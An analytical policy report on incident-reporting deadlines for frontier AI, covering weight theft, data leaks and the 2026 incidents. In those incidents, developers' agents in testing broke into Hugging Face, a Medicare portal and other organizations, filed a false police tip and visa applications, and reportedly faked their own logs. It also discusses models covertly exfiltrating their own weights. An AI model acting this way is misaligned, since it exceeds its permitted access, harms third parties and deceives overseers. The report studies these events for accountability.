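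DORA uses numbers to define a "major" incident, which makes a long delay harder to justify. For an incident that affects critical services, the tests include whether it has hit more than 100,000 clients and whether it has cost more than €100,000. A malicious intrusion that may lead to data loss can also be enough. A bank can check most of these within hours. The SEC rejected a numerical threshold because it would miss harm to a company's reputation, so it had to accept slower judgements.

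AI developers could count some things just as quickly, such as how many outside systems an agent entered or how long it ran without supervision. Nobody has a comparable measure of how much a model's deception increases the risk of a catastrophe.

The bank must submit an intermediate report within 72 hours of the first notification and a final report within a month of the latest intermediate report.

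### A warning first

The EU's NIS2 directive covers energy, transport, health care, digital infrastructure and other essential services. An organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware, and a final report within a month of that notification. If the incident is still going on when the final report is due, the organisation sends a progress report then and the final report later.

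The early warning states only whether the organisation suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. The 72-hour notification adds a first assessment of severity and impact, along with any technical traces of the attacker. A hospital that discovers an attack at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 would send its warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and its notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If it used all of that time, its final report would be due on 4 April.

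An incident can be significant if it is *capable* of causing severe disruption, so the attack on the hospital can qualify before any ward closes. But the 24 hours run from when the hospital becomes aware of the *significant* incident, which is ambiguous in the same way as California's "discovering". The hospital could argue that on Monday it knew only of an intrusion and didn't realise until Wednesday that the attack could disrupt treatment. Its first warning would then be due on Thursday. This is the weaker reading, because the directive's reporting stages make sense only if an organisation reports before it has fully assessed the incident. A national authority might still have to argue against it.

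Organisations can also comply by telling the authority only that something suspicious has happened and that they have begun investigating. This is fine for the first 24 hours, since the notice is meant to let the authority prepare and perhaps warn others. The authority is supposed to reply within 24 hours where possible, with initial feedback and, if asked, advice, so an organisation that expects useful help has a reason to send more information.

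Uninformative updates are a bigger problem. In the SEC filings Greenberg Traurig reviewed, amended reports mainly confirmed that operations had resumed with no material impact, and often left unclear when the company had discovered the additional information. An amendment is due four business days after a company obtains the missing facts, so without that date an outsider can't tell whether it was filed on time. A staged AI rule should require each update to state when the developer learned each new fact.

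### One incident under five rules

A single company would not normally face all five rules, but applying them to the same incident shows how their time limits differ. Suppose a company becomes aware of an incident at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027. In one case, it judges the incident serious at 3 p.m. that Wednesday, and in the other it never reaches a judgement.

| Rule | First report due if judged on Wednesday | First report due if never judged |
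|---|---|---|
| SEC Item 1.05 | Tuesday 9 March | No fixed date, but the company must not delay unreasonably |
| US bank rule | Friday 5 March, 3 a.m. | No fixed date |
| US product safety | Thursday 4 March, 3 p.m. | Tuesday 16 March, if a diligent investigation would have found a hazard |
| DORA | Wednesday 3 March, 7 p.m. | No fixed date |
| NIS2, if awareness means knowing of the event | Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m. | Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m. |
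| NIS2, if awareness means knowing that it is significant | Thursday 4 March, 3 p.m. | No fixed date |

DORA's four-hour period is the shortest in the table, but it doesn't protect against a firm that fails to reach a judgement. The product-safety rule does protect against this, although its period is much longer, at ten working days.

### Thresholds and timing for AI

The Frontier Model Forum, the trade body of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, wants more time for analysis. In its May 2026 recommendations, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, the Forum says that some deadlines implicitly assume a company has already found the root cause or assessed the full impact. It says such deadlines lead to unreliable reports or put unrealistic burdens on the people who write them. The Forum doesn't propose a number of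 hours or days.

This is a good argument against requiring a complete report within 72 hours but a weak one against requiring a short notice, because a bank can make its 36-hour notification by telephone and a NIS2 warning doesn't have to identify a root cause. The phased reporting that Wei and Heim suggest would let the government decide whether it needs to respond while the developer keeps investigating. Their paper excludes security incidents such as attacks on a developer's systems, so it offers less direct support for early notices about stolen weights.

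The Forum also wants precise definitions, with concrete thresholds or categories of harm, written with help from the companies that must report. It too worries about a flood of trivial reports, and adds that vague definitions would lead each company to report different things. Wei and Heim also want clear thresholds. They cite a 13.1% fall in consumer complaints about breaches in US states that closed the encryption-key loophole in their data-breach laws. That loophole was easy to identify and close, though.

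A law could list types of AI incident, or it could set thresholds for outcomes, for what a system does, or for breaches of procedure. Wei and Heim don't think anyone yet knows which is best. A threshold based on what the system did has a clear advantage for timing, because developers can often confirm the system's behaviour from logs within a day but may need weeks to establish the resulting harm.

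Developers have an interest in narrow definitions, but the worry about too many reports isn't only self-serving. The burden of reading them depends on their length. The invented developer with 100 suspicious events a year filed 52 reports under a three-day rule. If an official needed 20 minutes to read each one, reading them all would take about 17 hours a year, and reports from ten such developers would take one person about a month of work. Following up on the serious ones would take far longer. The Frontier Model Forum is right that governments should build the capacity to respond when they impose the duty to report.

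The Forum prefers voluntary sharing for near misses. Its members agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum credits this exchange with concrete safety improvements but gives no figures. The exchange is so far a pilot among members, and the Forum is still exploring how to share information with governments. If a developer reported a near miss only through the exchange, its competitors would learn of it but a regulator would not.

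Voluntary reporting systems in other industries have a mixed record, according to Wei and Heim. The US aviation system, which NASA runs so that pilots and others needn't report to their own regulator, has received more than two million reports since 1975. A railway system on the same model attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. AI looks more like the railways in some ways, because developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical data. The AI industry also has almost no labour unions, which help run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes.

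The Forum also warns that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report. The SEC's approach, under which warning others doesn't in itself amount to a finding of materiality, would work for laws whose deadlines run from a determination. It would work less well in New York and Illinois, where the 72 hours start based on what a developer has learned, whether or not it shares that information. A message warning other developers about an escaped agent would be good evidence of when the sender had a reasonable belief. Lawmakers could bar regulators from using such messages as evidence, but regulators would lose one of the few dated records of what a developer knew.

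## Reporting stolen model weights and leaked data

If someone steals a copy of a frontier model's weights and nobody has been harmed, the EU Code gives the developer five days to report the theft. The laws of California, New York and Illinois require a report only if the theft results in death or bodily injury, when it is too late for the report to help prevent that harm. In many cases the developer would never learn that its model had played a part in the harm.

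### Why weight theft is hard to time

Most reporting rules depend on a company being able to tell when something is missing. Staff at a nuclear plant can detect a loss of plutonium by weighing what is left and comparing it with their records. But a thief who copies model weights leaves the originals in place, so the model keeps working and the only trace may be a network log entry showing a large outbound transfer.

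That trace can be hard to interpret. If the weights fill a 1,000-gigabyte file and the logs show that 500 gigabytes went to an unknown server, the thief may have half the file or a compressed copy of the whole model. Engineers often shrink models by storing each number less precisely, and a thief who did this first could fit the whole model into 500 gigabytes with only a modest loss of quality. If the thief also encrypted the traffic, investigators can learn little from it except its size. The logs may also be incomplete because, as act legal explains, the signs that lead up to an incident are often scattered, overwritten or lost by the time a company becomes aware of it.

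Stolen weights may cause harm months after the theft. A developer has a record of the conversations when a criminal misuses a chatbot through its service, but not when someone runs stolen weights on private machines. That person can also retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. If malicious software shuts down a hospital's network eight months after the theft, investigators could analyse every line of it without learning which model helped to write it.

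Nobody can recall model weights once they have been copied. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly online. A fast report can't undo a leak, so its value depends on what a government can still do. The government might interrupt a transfer in progress, but only if it gets the report within hours. It can also help find the thief, warn other developers that have the same weakness, and prepare for attacks that the model makes easier. Those steps are still worth taking a week later, but probably not after a year.

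### Copies, partial copies and intrusions

"Weight theft" covers a thief taking all or part of the weights file, an intruder gaining access to the weights without copying them, and a model sending its own weights to an outside server.

Whether a developer must report a partial theft can depend on how the law defines weights. California's law, as AGORA reproduces it, defines a model weight as a single numerical parameter, so taking any part of the file is exfiltration. Representative Moran's bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), defines weights as parameters sufficient to reproduce or use the model, so a third of the file may not qualify. The developer would probably still have to report the theft, because the bill also covers attempts that had a credible prospect of success, and a thief who took a third of the file presumably had one.

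An intruder who copies nothing can still do serious damage by altering the weights. The developer could then be serving customers a model that behaves normally until it meets a secret trigger. This is a good reason to count unauthorized access on its own as an incident, but counting all unauthorized access goes too far. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies California's clause on weights but drops the requirement of injury. Read literally, it would count an engineer opening the weights on Monday after their permission lapsed on Friday as a critical safety incident.

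The state laws are stricter when a model copies itself out than when a person steals it. Under their provision on deception, the developer must report the transfer, even if no one was injured, if the model hid it from the developer in a way that demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe. If a foreign spy took the same file by the same route, the developer would have no duty to report until someone was injured.

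Moran's bill covers behaviour "suggesting" that a model is trying to exfiltrate weights "outside of a testing environment". The last phrase could describe where the model is when it acts or where the weights end up. If a model in a test sends its weights to a server in another country, the bill covers the event only under the second reading. That reading makes more sense, since the weights have escaped whether or not the model was in a test.

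A Senate bill goes further than any of these, but it covers only companies that supply frontier models to the Pentagon. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, would give contractors 72 hours from discovery to report a theft of weights, unauthorized access to them, a model's attempt to take them, or credible evidence of an attempt. They would have seven days to report other material vulnerabilities. The two lists overlap, since the first includes "material vulnerabilities" relating to theft and the second includes flaws that could permit "extraction" of a model, so a careful contractor would use the shorter deadline.

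The table assumes that nobody has been injured.

| Event | California, New York, Illinois | EU Code | Moran's bill | Gillibrand's bill | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy | Not reportable | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable |
| Partial copy | Not reportable | Probably reportable | Probably reportable, at least as an attempt | Reportable | Reportable |
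| Access without copying | Not reportable | Only if it is a serious cybersecurity breach | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable |
| Failed attempt | Not reportable | Probably not reportable | Reportable if it had a credible prospect of success | Reportable if the evidence is credible | Not reportable without access |
| Model copies itself out | Only if its deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Reportable | Reportable, perhaps not during tests | Reportable | Reportable |

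Moran's bill also requires developers to report some near misses, namely thefts that were reasonably likely and would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety, but failed only by luck. For example, an intruder might reach the weights and then lose his internet connection. If the developer's own safeguards had stopped him, this clause wouldn't apply, but the clause on attempted theft still might. This distinction is sensible, because a theft that failed by luck is more alarming than one the defences blocked.

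None of the bills has become law. LegiScan listed Moran's bill in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in July (*AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026) and later listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the same committee (*FRONTIER Act*).

### Should an injury be necessary?

*What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a commentary on the law, says late amendments added the requirement of "death or bodily injury" to the bill's clauses on model weights and loss of control.

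There are decent reasons for the condition. Not every stolen model is dangerous, and a developer loses little from the theft of weights it planned to publish a month later. A report about a recent theft may also describe a weakness the developer hasn't fixed, which makes the office that receives it a target. And a state emergency office can't pursue a foreign intelligence service. The FBI can try to, and the developer has its own commercial reasons to call it.

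The last of these is the best argument, but it mainly supports sending the report somewhere else, not waiting for an injury. A developer also has reasons not to tell anyone, such as embarrassment, lawsuits and worried customers. If it stays silent, nobody can warn its competitors about an intruder who may well try them next. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, backs Moran's bill because he thinks leaders need to hear of risks before incidents grow into bigger threats, according to Gladewater Mirror. His argument applies especially well to stolen model weights, because any injury would come after the theft.

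Too many reports are less of a concern for confirmed copying, which should be very rare, and more of one for attempts and mere access. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, points out that three of the Act's four kinds of incident require no harm, and reads the clause on loss of control as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. A regulator might receive many reports under that reading, but might want them given the incidents of 2026.

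A law could distinguish dangerous thefts from harmless ones by the capabilities of the stolen model. Large developers must already publish frameworks with thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. A legislature could require developers to report the theft of any model that had crossed one of those thresholds. The developer would have made that judgement before the theft, so its staff wouldn't have to debate it with a reporting deadline approaching.

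New York's law already allows a voluntary version of this. The act, as published by the New York State Senate, requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer secures unreleased weights, and it lets the Attorney General seek a penalty from a developer that doesn't follow its own framework. If a developer committed in its framework to telling the government about any confirmed theft within three days, the state could seek a penalty if it broke that commitment, but the law doesn't require developers to make one.

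According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July text of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new incident reporting duties on developers, and it was aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. Its federal duty to report weight theft would have been broader than the state duties it displaced. However, the summary gives no reporting deadline, and the later revision of the bill leaves stronger state laws in place.

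### One theft on a single calendar

The rules are easiest to compare by applying them to one hypothetical theft. On Monday 1 March 2027 (day 0), an intruder copies all of a frontier model's weights. On day 20, a monitor flags the traffic. At 9 a.m. on day 22, an engineer traces the traffic to the server that holds the weights, which is enough for a reasonable belief that someone has taken them. On day 30, investigators confirm that the intruder copied all the weights. Nobody knows of any harm.

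The table treats the two bills as if they were in force and applies the nuclear rules by analogy. It also assumes that the developer has signed the EU Code, supplies the Pentagon and is a public company.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Calculation | First report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Nothing, because nobody is injured | None | Never |
| New York RAISE Act | Nothing, because nobody is injured | None | Never |
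| Illinois SB 315 | Nothing, because nobody is injured | None | Never |
| EU Code | Awareness, on day 22 or day 30 | 22 + 5, or 30 + 5 | Day 27 (28 March) or day 35 (5 April) |
| Moran's bill | Reasonable belief, day 22 | 22 + 7 | Day 29 (30 March) |
| Gillibrand's bill | Discovery, taken as day 22 | 22 + 3 | Day 25 (26 March) |
| SEC Item 1.05 | Decision that the theft is material, taken as day 30 | 30 + 4 business days | Day 36 (6 April) |
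| Nuclear theft rule | Reason to believe, day 22 | 9 a.m. + 1 hour | Day 22 (23 March), 10 a.m. |
| Nuclear written report | Discovery, day 22 | 22 + 60 | Day 82 (22 May) |
| Nuclear Part 21 | Written record of the problem on day 22, finding of a hazard on day 30 | 30 + 5 working days + 2 days | Day 39 (9 April) |

If the state laws had no injury condition, New York and Illinois would get a report on day 25. California would get one on day 37 if the developer is considered to have "discovered" the theft on day 22, or on day 45 if it is considered to have done so on day 30. Choosing 15 days over 72 hours as the deadline would delay the report by 12 days here, but under the injury condition no report is required at all.

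Moran's deadline falls a day before the investigators finish. In his announcement, Moran gave developers seven days from "discovering" the activity, but the bill counts from when the developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that it has occurred, so the developer can't wait for confirmation. Commerce could require a faster report if the theft posed an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and would then have to tell congressional leaders within 48 hours of receiving the report.

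Penalties for late reporting would also be higher than under the state laws. Moran's bill sets a maximum penalty of $2 million and treats each day of a continuing violation as a separate offence. A developer that waited until day 36 would be seven days late and could owe up to $14 million. The bill also bars the use of a report in lawsuits, prosecutions or regulatory action against the developer that filed it, except to enforce the reporting duty. This addresses much of the worry that plaintiffs could build a case on a candid report. Both Moran's and Gillibrand's bills require the report to include the date of discovery.

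When a model is stolen, its "involvement" under the EU Code is clear, so the usual question of when the company knew of it doesn't arise. It is still unclear how sure the developer must be that the theft happened, and a cautious developer would file by day 27. A developer that hasn't signed the Code would have trouble defending any date much after day 35.

The SEC deadline is the least certain in the table because it depends on when the company decides that the theft is material. The weights are surely among a frontier developer's most valuable assets, so the company may be able to decide before the investigation ends. If it decides on day 22, the filing is due on 29 March, day 28. The filing would be public, so the thief could read it.

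The earliest report, required by the nuclear theft rule, still arrives 22 days after the copying. The nuclear 60-day report, on day 82, would come far too late to serve as a first notice. Part 21's procedure is faster in this case only because the investigators finished on day 30. Otherwise, an interim report would have been due on day 82.

A second Senate bill would require the largest Pentagon AI suppliers to report known or suspected material incidents, including theft, with each bid and to recertify the information at least every 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). The bill's 72-hour deadline applies only to an acute national security risk. If the invented developer had last certified on day 10 and judged that the theft did not pose such a risk, the Defense Department might not hear of it until day 100.

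The GDPR could also apply. The EDPB said in a December 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, because people can sometimes extract the data from it. If that were possible here, the theft might be a personal data breach. The developer would have until day 33 to notify a regulator, counting from confirmation on day 30, unless it judged the breach unlikely to put anyone at risk.

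### When the injury comes later

Now suppose that on day 200 someone uses the stolen model to attack a water company, and several people fall ill. On day 230, police seize the attacker's computer, find the weights on it, and tell the developer that day. The theft has now resulted in bodily injury, so the state reporting deadlines start to run. Reports are due in New York and Illinois on day 233 (20 October) and in California on day 245 (1 November), if "discovering" in California's law means learning of the link between the theft and the injuries.

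New York would therefore learn of the theft 211 days after the developer first had good reason to believe it had happened, even though the developer would have complied with the law throughout. The 24-hour emergency duty wouldn't have helped, because it depends on the same definition.

The duty to report also arises in this example partly by luck, because the police found the weights. If the attacker had wiped the computer, the developer might never have learned enough to believe that its model was involved, and then it would have had no duty to report a theft that made several people ill. A skilled thief is presumably more likely to hide the connection, so the condition is least effective for the thefts that are most important to report.

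### No confirmed theft of a frontier model

No confirmed or credibly suspected theft of a frontier model's weights appears to be public. The known leaks involve smaller models. LLaMA was far below the threshold of 10^26 operations, and the older Mistral model that leaked in January 2024 most likely was too. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had released a compressed copy. In both cases the weights leaked through people with legitimate access, so monitoring for break-ins might not have detected anything unusual.

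In an announcement carried by Capitol Releases, senators supporting a bill on information sharing say that foreign adversaries are increasingly trying to steal American AI through cyberattacks, model theft and "distillation". Distillation means training a new model on an existing model's answers. It can copy many of the model's abilities at a fraction of the cost, but none of the clauses on stolen weights would cover it, because the weights never leave the developer's servers. The senators do not identify any actual theft of weights in the announcement.

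The lack of public cases is only mildly reassuring. The public would not hear about a theft that a developer failed to detect, lawfully kept to itself, or reported confidentially.

### Which data leaks start a clock

Developers also hold a lot of data besides weights, and the frontier AI laws mostly don't cover it. Older laws determine whether a leak of this data must be reported by a deadline, and their rules depend more on the kind of data than on the kind of company.

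Reporting rules are clearest for personal data. The GDPR gives a company 72 hours to notify a regulator of a breach. California and New York require companies to tell affected residents within 30 days of discovering a breach, but only for listed types of information, such as a name together with a Social Security number, or a username together with its password. A leaked list of names and email addresses could therefore trigger the GDPR deadline but not the California or New York deadlines.

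No reporting rule specifically covers customers' prompts and files. They often contain personal data, in which case the rules on personal data apply. If the developer holds them on behalf of a business customer, the customer is normally the one that must notify the regulator. If a developer confirms on Wednesday that an intruder copied a law firm's files and tells the firm at 9 a.m. on Friday, the firm's 72-hour deadline is 9 a.m. on Monday. The GDPR deadline would not apply to a file that contained an unannounced merger plan but no personal data, so the customer would have to rely on its contract for prompt notice.

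Theft of training data usually doesn't trigger a reporting deadline either, unless the data is personal. Much of it is public text, and for licensed books or images the duty to tell the owner depends on the licence. Tampering with training data is more dangerous than copying it, because tampering can change how the finished model behaves. Gillibrand's bill therefore gives contractors 72 hours to report poisoned or altered training data. It counts theft of the same data as an incident only if a foreign adversary is behind it or the theft is part of a wider supply chain compromise.

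Source code and other trade secrets are subject to the fewest reporting rules. A public company might have to disclose the loss if it is material to investors. In the EU, the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to give an early warning within 24 hours of a severe incident affecting a product's security, and a fuller notice within 72 hours, according to Kennedys' *Comparative overview of reporting requirements under EU data protection and cybersecurity laws*. That could apply if an intruder tampered with the code of an app the developer sells in the EU, but probably not if the intruder only read the code.

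| What leaked | What can start a clock | What usually starts none |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | GDPR; state breach laws for listed types of data | Data that poses little risk to anyone |
| Customers' prompts and files | The same laws, if the files contain personal data; the customer's contract | Confidential business documents |
| Training data | GDPR, if it includes personal data; Gillibrand's bill, if someone altered it | Public or licensed text |
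| Source code and trade secrets | SEC rule, if the loss is material; Cyber Resilience Act, if a product's security suffers; Gillibrand's bill, if a foreign adversary is involved | Most other thefts and accidental leaks |

It seems right not to set a deadline for reporting the theft of most trade secrets to a safety regulator, because the company bears the loss and can sue the thief. Code that protects the public is an exception. Someone who steals the program a developer uses to detect dangerous requests can study it and work out how to get past it. No law in force gives the developer a deadline for reporting such a theft to a safety regulator.

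### Two leaks and their dates

OpenAI's notice about a breach at Mixpanel, its web analytics supplier, gives an unusually clear set of dates. Mixpanel learned on 9 November 2025 that an attacker had exported a dataset. It told OpenAI that it was investigating, then shared the affected data with OpenAI on 25 November. OpenAI published its notice the next day. The data included names, email addresses and approximate locations of people with accounts on OpenAI's developer platform. OpenAI said that no chats, passwords or payment details had leaked.

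OpenAI received the data 16 days after Mixpanel discovered the breach, and told the public a day later. If OpenAI became aware for GDPR purposes on 25 November, any notice to a regulator was due by 28 November. The deadline was earlier if Mixpanel's previous message had already made OpenAI reasonably certain that the breach included its users' data, but the notice doesn't give the date of that message. Under a rule like HIPAA's, a 72-hour deadline could have expired on 12 November if Mixpanel counted as OpenAI's agent. The leak was fairly mild, and most of the delay occurred at Mixpanel.

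On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally included internal source code in a public release of Claude Code, its programming tool. An outsider spotted the code and announced it online, and copies had spread by the time Anthropic confirmed the leak that same day. The company blamed a packaging error and said the release had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials.

By that account, the leak involved no personal data, so Anthropic had no deadline to report it under the GDPR or the state breach laws. The frontier AI laws didn't apply either, because they mention weights but not code. Anthropic still confirmed the leak within hours, presumably because the code was already public. A developer would not face the same pressure to disclose if someone secretly copied its weights.

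## How long developers took to report the incidents of 2026

Anthropic confirmed its source code leak within hours because outsiders had already found the code. When AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other people's systems, the companies took between nine days and several months to tell anyone outside the company, and in one case possibly more than a year. For most of that time they didn't know what had happened, and a reporting deadline could not have directly made them find out sooner.

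The table shows the number of days from the start of each incident to the first known notice to a victim, an agency or the public. It gives ranges where only the month of the incident is known.

| Incident | Began | Developer detected it | First known notice | Days undetected | Days from detection to notice | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | 20 July, to Hugging Face | 8 | 1 | 9 |
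| OpenAI's agent on the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September, to Services Australia | Up to 54 | At least 29 | 83 |
| Anthropic's models in three organizations | April (earliest case) | 23 to 30 July | 30 July, to the public | 84 to 120 | 0 to 7 | 91 to 120 |
| Anthropic's false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October, to Philadelphia police | 72 | 9 | 81 |
| Anthropic's visa applications | August 2025 or May 2026 | Between July and October 2026 | About 8 October, to the State Department | Unknown | Unknown | 403 to 433, or 130 to 160 |

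In the four cases with a known or approximate detection date, the incident went undetected for about two-thirds or more of the total time. Only the Hugging Face case has a separate date for determination (20 July), so outsiders can't tell how long the company spent judging the incident in the other cases.

### Nine days at Hugging Face

While OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and said it had reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

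OpenAI describes what happened next in its technical report. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July, but the difference does not affect the table. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems, but nobody connected it with Hugging Face. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted Hugging Face again. The two companies then realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

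By OpenAI's dates, the company told Hugging Face on 20 July, the same day it learned that its models were involved, although Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* makes the delay sound deliberate. OpenAI had known of the harm since at least 17 July, and the EU Code distinguishes between knowing of harm and knowing that a model was involved.

Some other victims may have waited longer. The agents had also used accounts on four other services, and OpenAI (2026) said in an update on 28 July that it would continue to notify the owners of affected services.

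In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents communicating with each other without authorization, but nobody escalated the matter, according to a letter to Anthropic from Representative Greg Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat. This was an early warning rather than a discovery of the Hugging Face breach, which happened about six weeks later. It was arguably a near miss, and OpenAI might have prevented the breach if the team had recognised the importance of what it had seen.

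Nobody independent has fully checked OpenAI's dates. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, OpenAI let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the agents' behaviour, but only for the period from 26 June to 13 July. That period ended six days before the alert. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, says it is still an open question what OpenAI knew and when.

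### Twenty-nine days before an email to Australia

An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates from documents tabled in the Australian parliament on 23 November. The break-in happened around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California.

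After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI searched the records of what it called billions of agent runs. Its security team had documented the Medicare incident by 12 August, and OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email. The total is 83 days when both dates are in the same time zone.

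The 29 days between 12 August and the email are the hardest part of these delays to excuse. OpenAI had already documented the incident, and somebody else could have been using the weakness described in its email in the meantime. OpenAI may have needed some time to check the finding, but a short email would have been enough to get the fix started. Although Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles later called the impact relatively minor, even a minor breach of a government system needs fixing.

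The Australian government then added to the delay. OpenAI had emailed a public address for cybersecurity tips. Staff checked it once a day and first saw the email about 35 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office didn't hear of the breach until nine days after the email. A reporting law needs a recipient who is ready for the report, or the government can lose much of the time that a short deadline saves.

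Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time. He said that he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay and that investigators would also ask why the government's systems had not detected the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

### What Anthropic found by looking back

Anthropic started reviewing records of its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It found that its models had broken into three organizations, the first in April, and disclosed this on 30 July. Casar wrote that nothing in Anthropic's response to his questions suggested that the company's own systems would ever have caught the break-ins. That is a harsh reading, but the April break-in had gone unnoticed for about three months.

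Anthropic's review began with cybersecurity tests in which the models weren't supposed to have internet access. Anthropic later extended it to tests that deliberately allowed access, according to a company post quoted in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). The company then looked for less serious cases, which probably explains why the visa applications and the police tip came to light later.

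The false homicide tip has the clearest dates, because the police published them. Anthropic's model sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic found it on 28 September, and the police learned of it on 7 October. The Philadelphia police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. Detection took 72 of the 81 days, so the complaint is mainly about Anthropic's monitoring. The nine days between detection and reporting still look long for a false statement about a murder, even though a spam filter had stopped the tip before investigators saw it.

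The visa applications are harder to date. A State Department official told PJ Media that a model filed 19 of them in August 2025 and one in May 2026. Hoefer says the model filed the 20 applications in May and August, which suggests a single year but could mean two. If the official is right, more than 13 months passed before the department heard from Anthropic. If all the applications date from 2026, the longest delay was about four to five months, depending on the day in May.

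It's also uncertain when Anthropic first told the State Department. PJ Media dates this to Thursday 8 October, the day after the company told the Philadelphia police. Anthropic said it had informed the White House and notified every agency involved, according to the Greek news report *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία* (Reporter.gr), so the State Department could have heard slightly earlier through another office. A difference of a few days would matter under a 72-hour deadline but would barely change the total delay of several months.

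OpenAI's announcement seems to have prompted Anthropic's review, and the Hugging Face breach prompted the search that found the Medicare incident. A report can therefore help companies find other incidents sooner by showing them what to look for, but only if they hear about it. If OpenAI had only filed a confidential report in California, Anthropic would probably have started its review later, if at all.

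### Did anyone have to report the Hugging Face breach?

California's emergency office, Cal OES, says OpenAI did not have to report the breach to the state. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

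In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) reached a similar but more cautious conclusion in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Without an injury or a catastrophe, only the clause on deceptive models could apply. They thought it debatable whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because nobody outside the company yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The evidence for deception became stronger in August, when METR reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

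The clause also exempts tests, but only those designed to provoke the deception in question, and OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking ability. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstates the exemption when it says that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

According to Arnold and Llerena, the hardest part of the clause to satisfy is "materially increased catastrophic risk", because a break-in with limited financial damage and no injuries is far from a catastrophe. But OpenAI's technical report calls the agents' abilities a critical shift in the security landscape, and a determined regulator could have cited that description to argue that the clause was met. Cal OES's conclusion is defensible, though the question was closer than Snow's answer suggests.

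A duty to report would not have made OpenAI disclose its role any sooner. Counting from 20 July, California's 15-day deadline under SB 53 would have ended on 4 August, and OpenAI had announced its role by 21 July. OpenAI would also have met the 72-hour deadline in SB 1047, a vetoed bill that State Senator Scott Wiener believes would have covered the breach. California had no right to ask for more than OpenAI chose to publish, and even a report under SB 53 would have required little more than a date and a short summary.

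OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but has since asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

### The EU's answer, and its limits

OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. Bastians and Herbosch argue that the breach was reportable under the AI Act but that similar incidents may not be. If it counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, the first report was due on 25 July, five days after the company learned of its models' involvement. The date OpenAI told the AI Office doesn't appear to be public, so outsiders can't check whether it met that deadline. The Commission couldn't enforce the duty until 2 August.

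The doubt about future incidents comes largely from the Act's exemption for research, testing and development of models not yet on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that it is unclear how the exemption applies to a model that escapes from a contained test and affects real systems.

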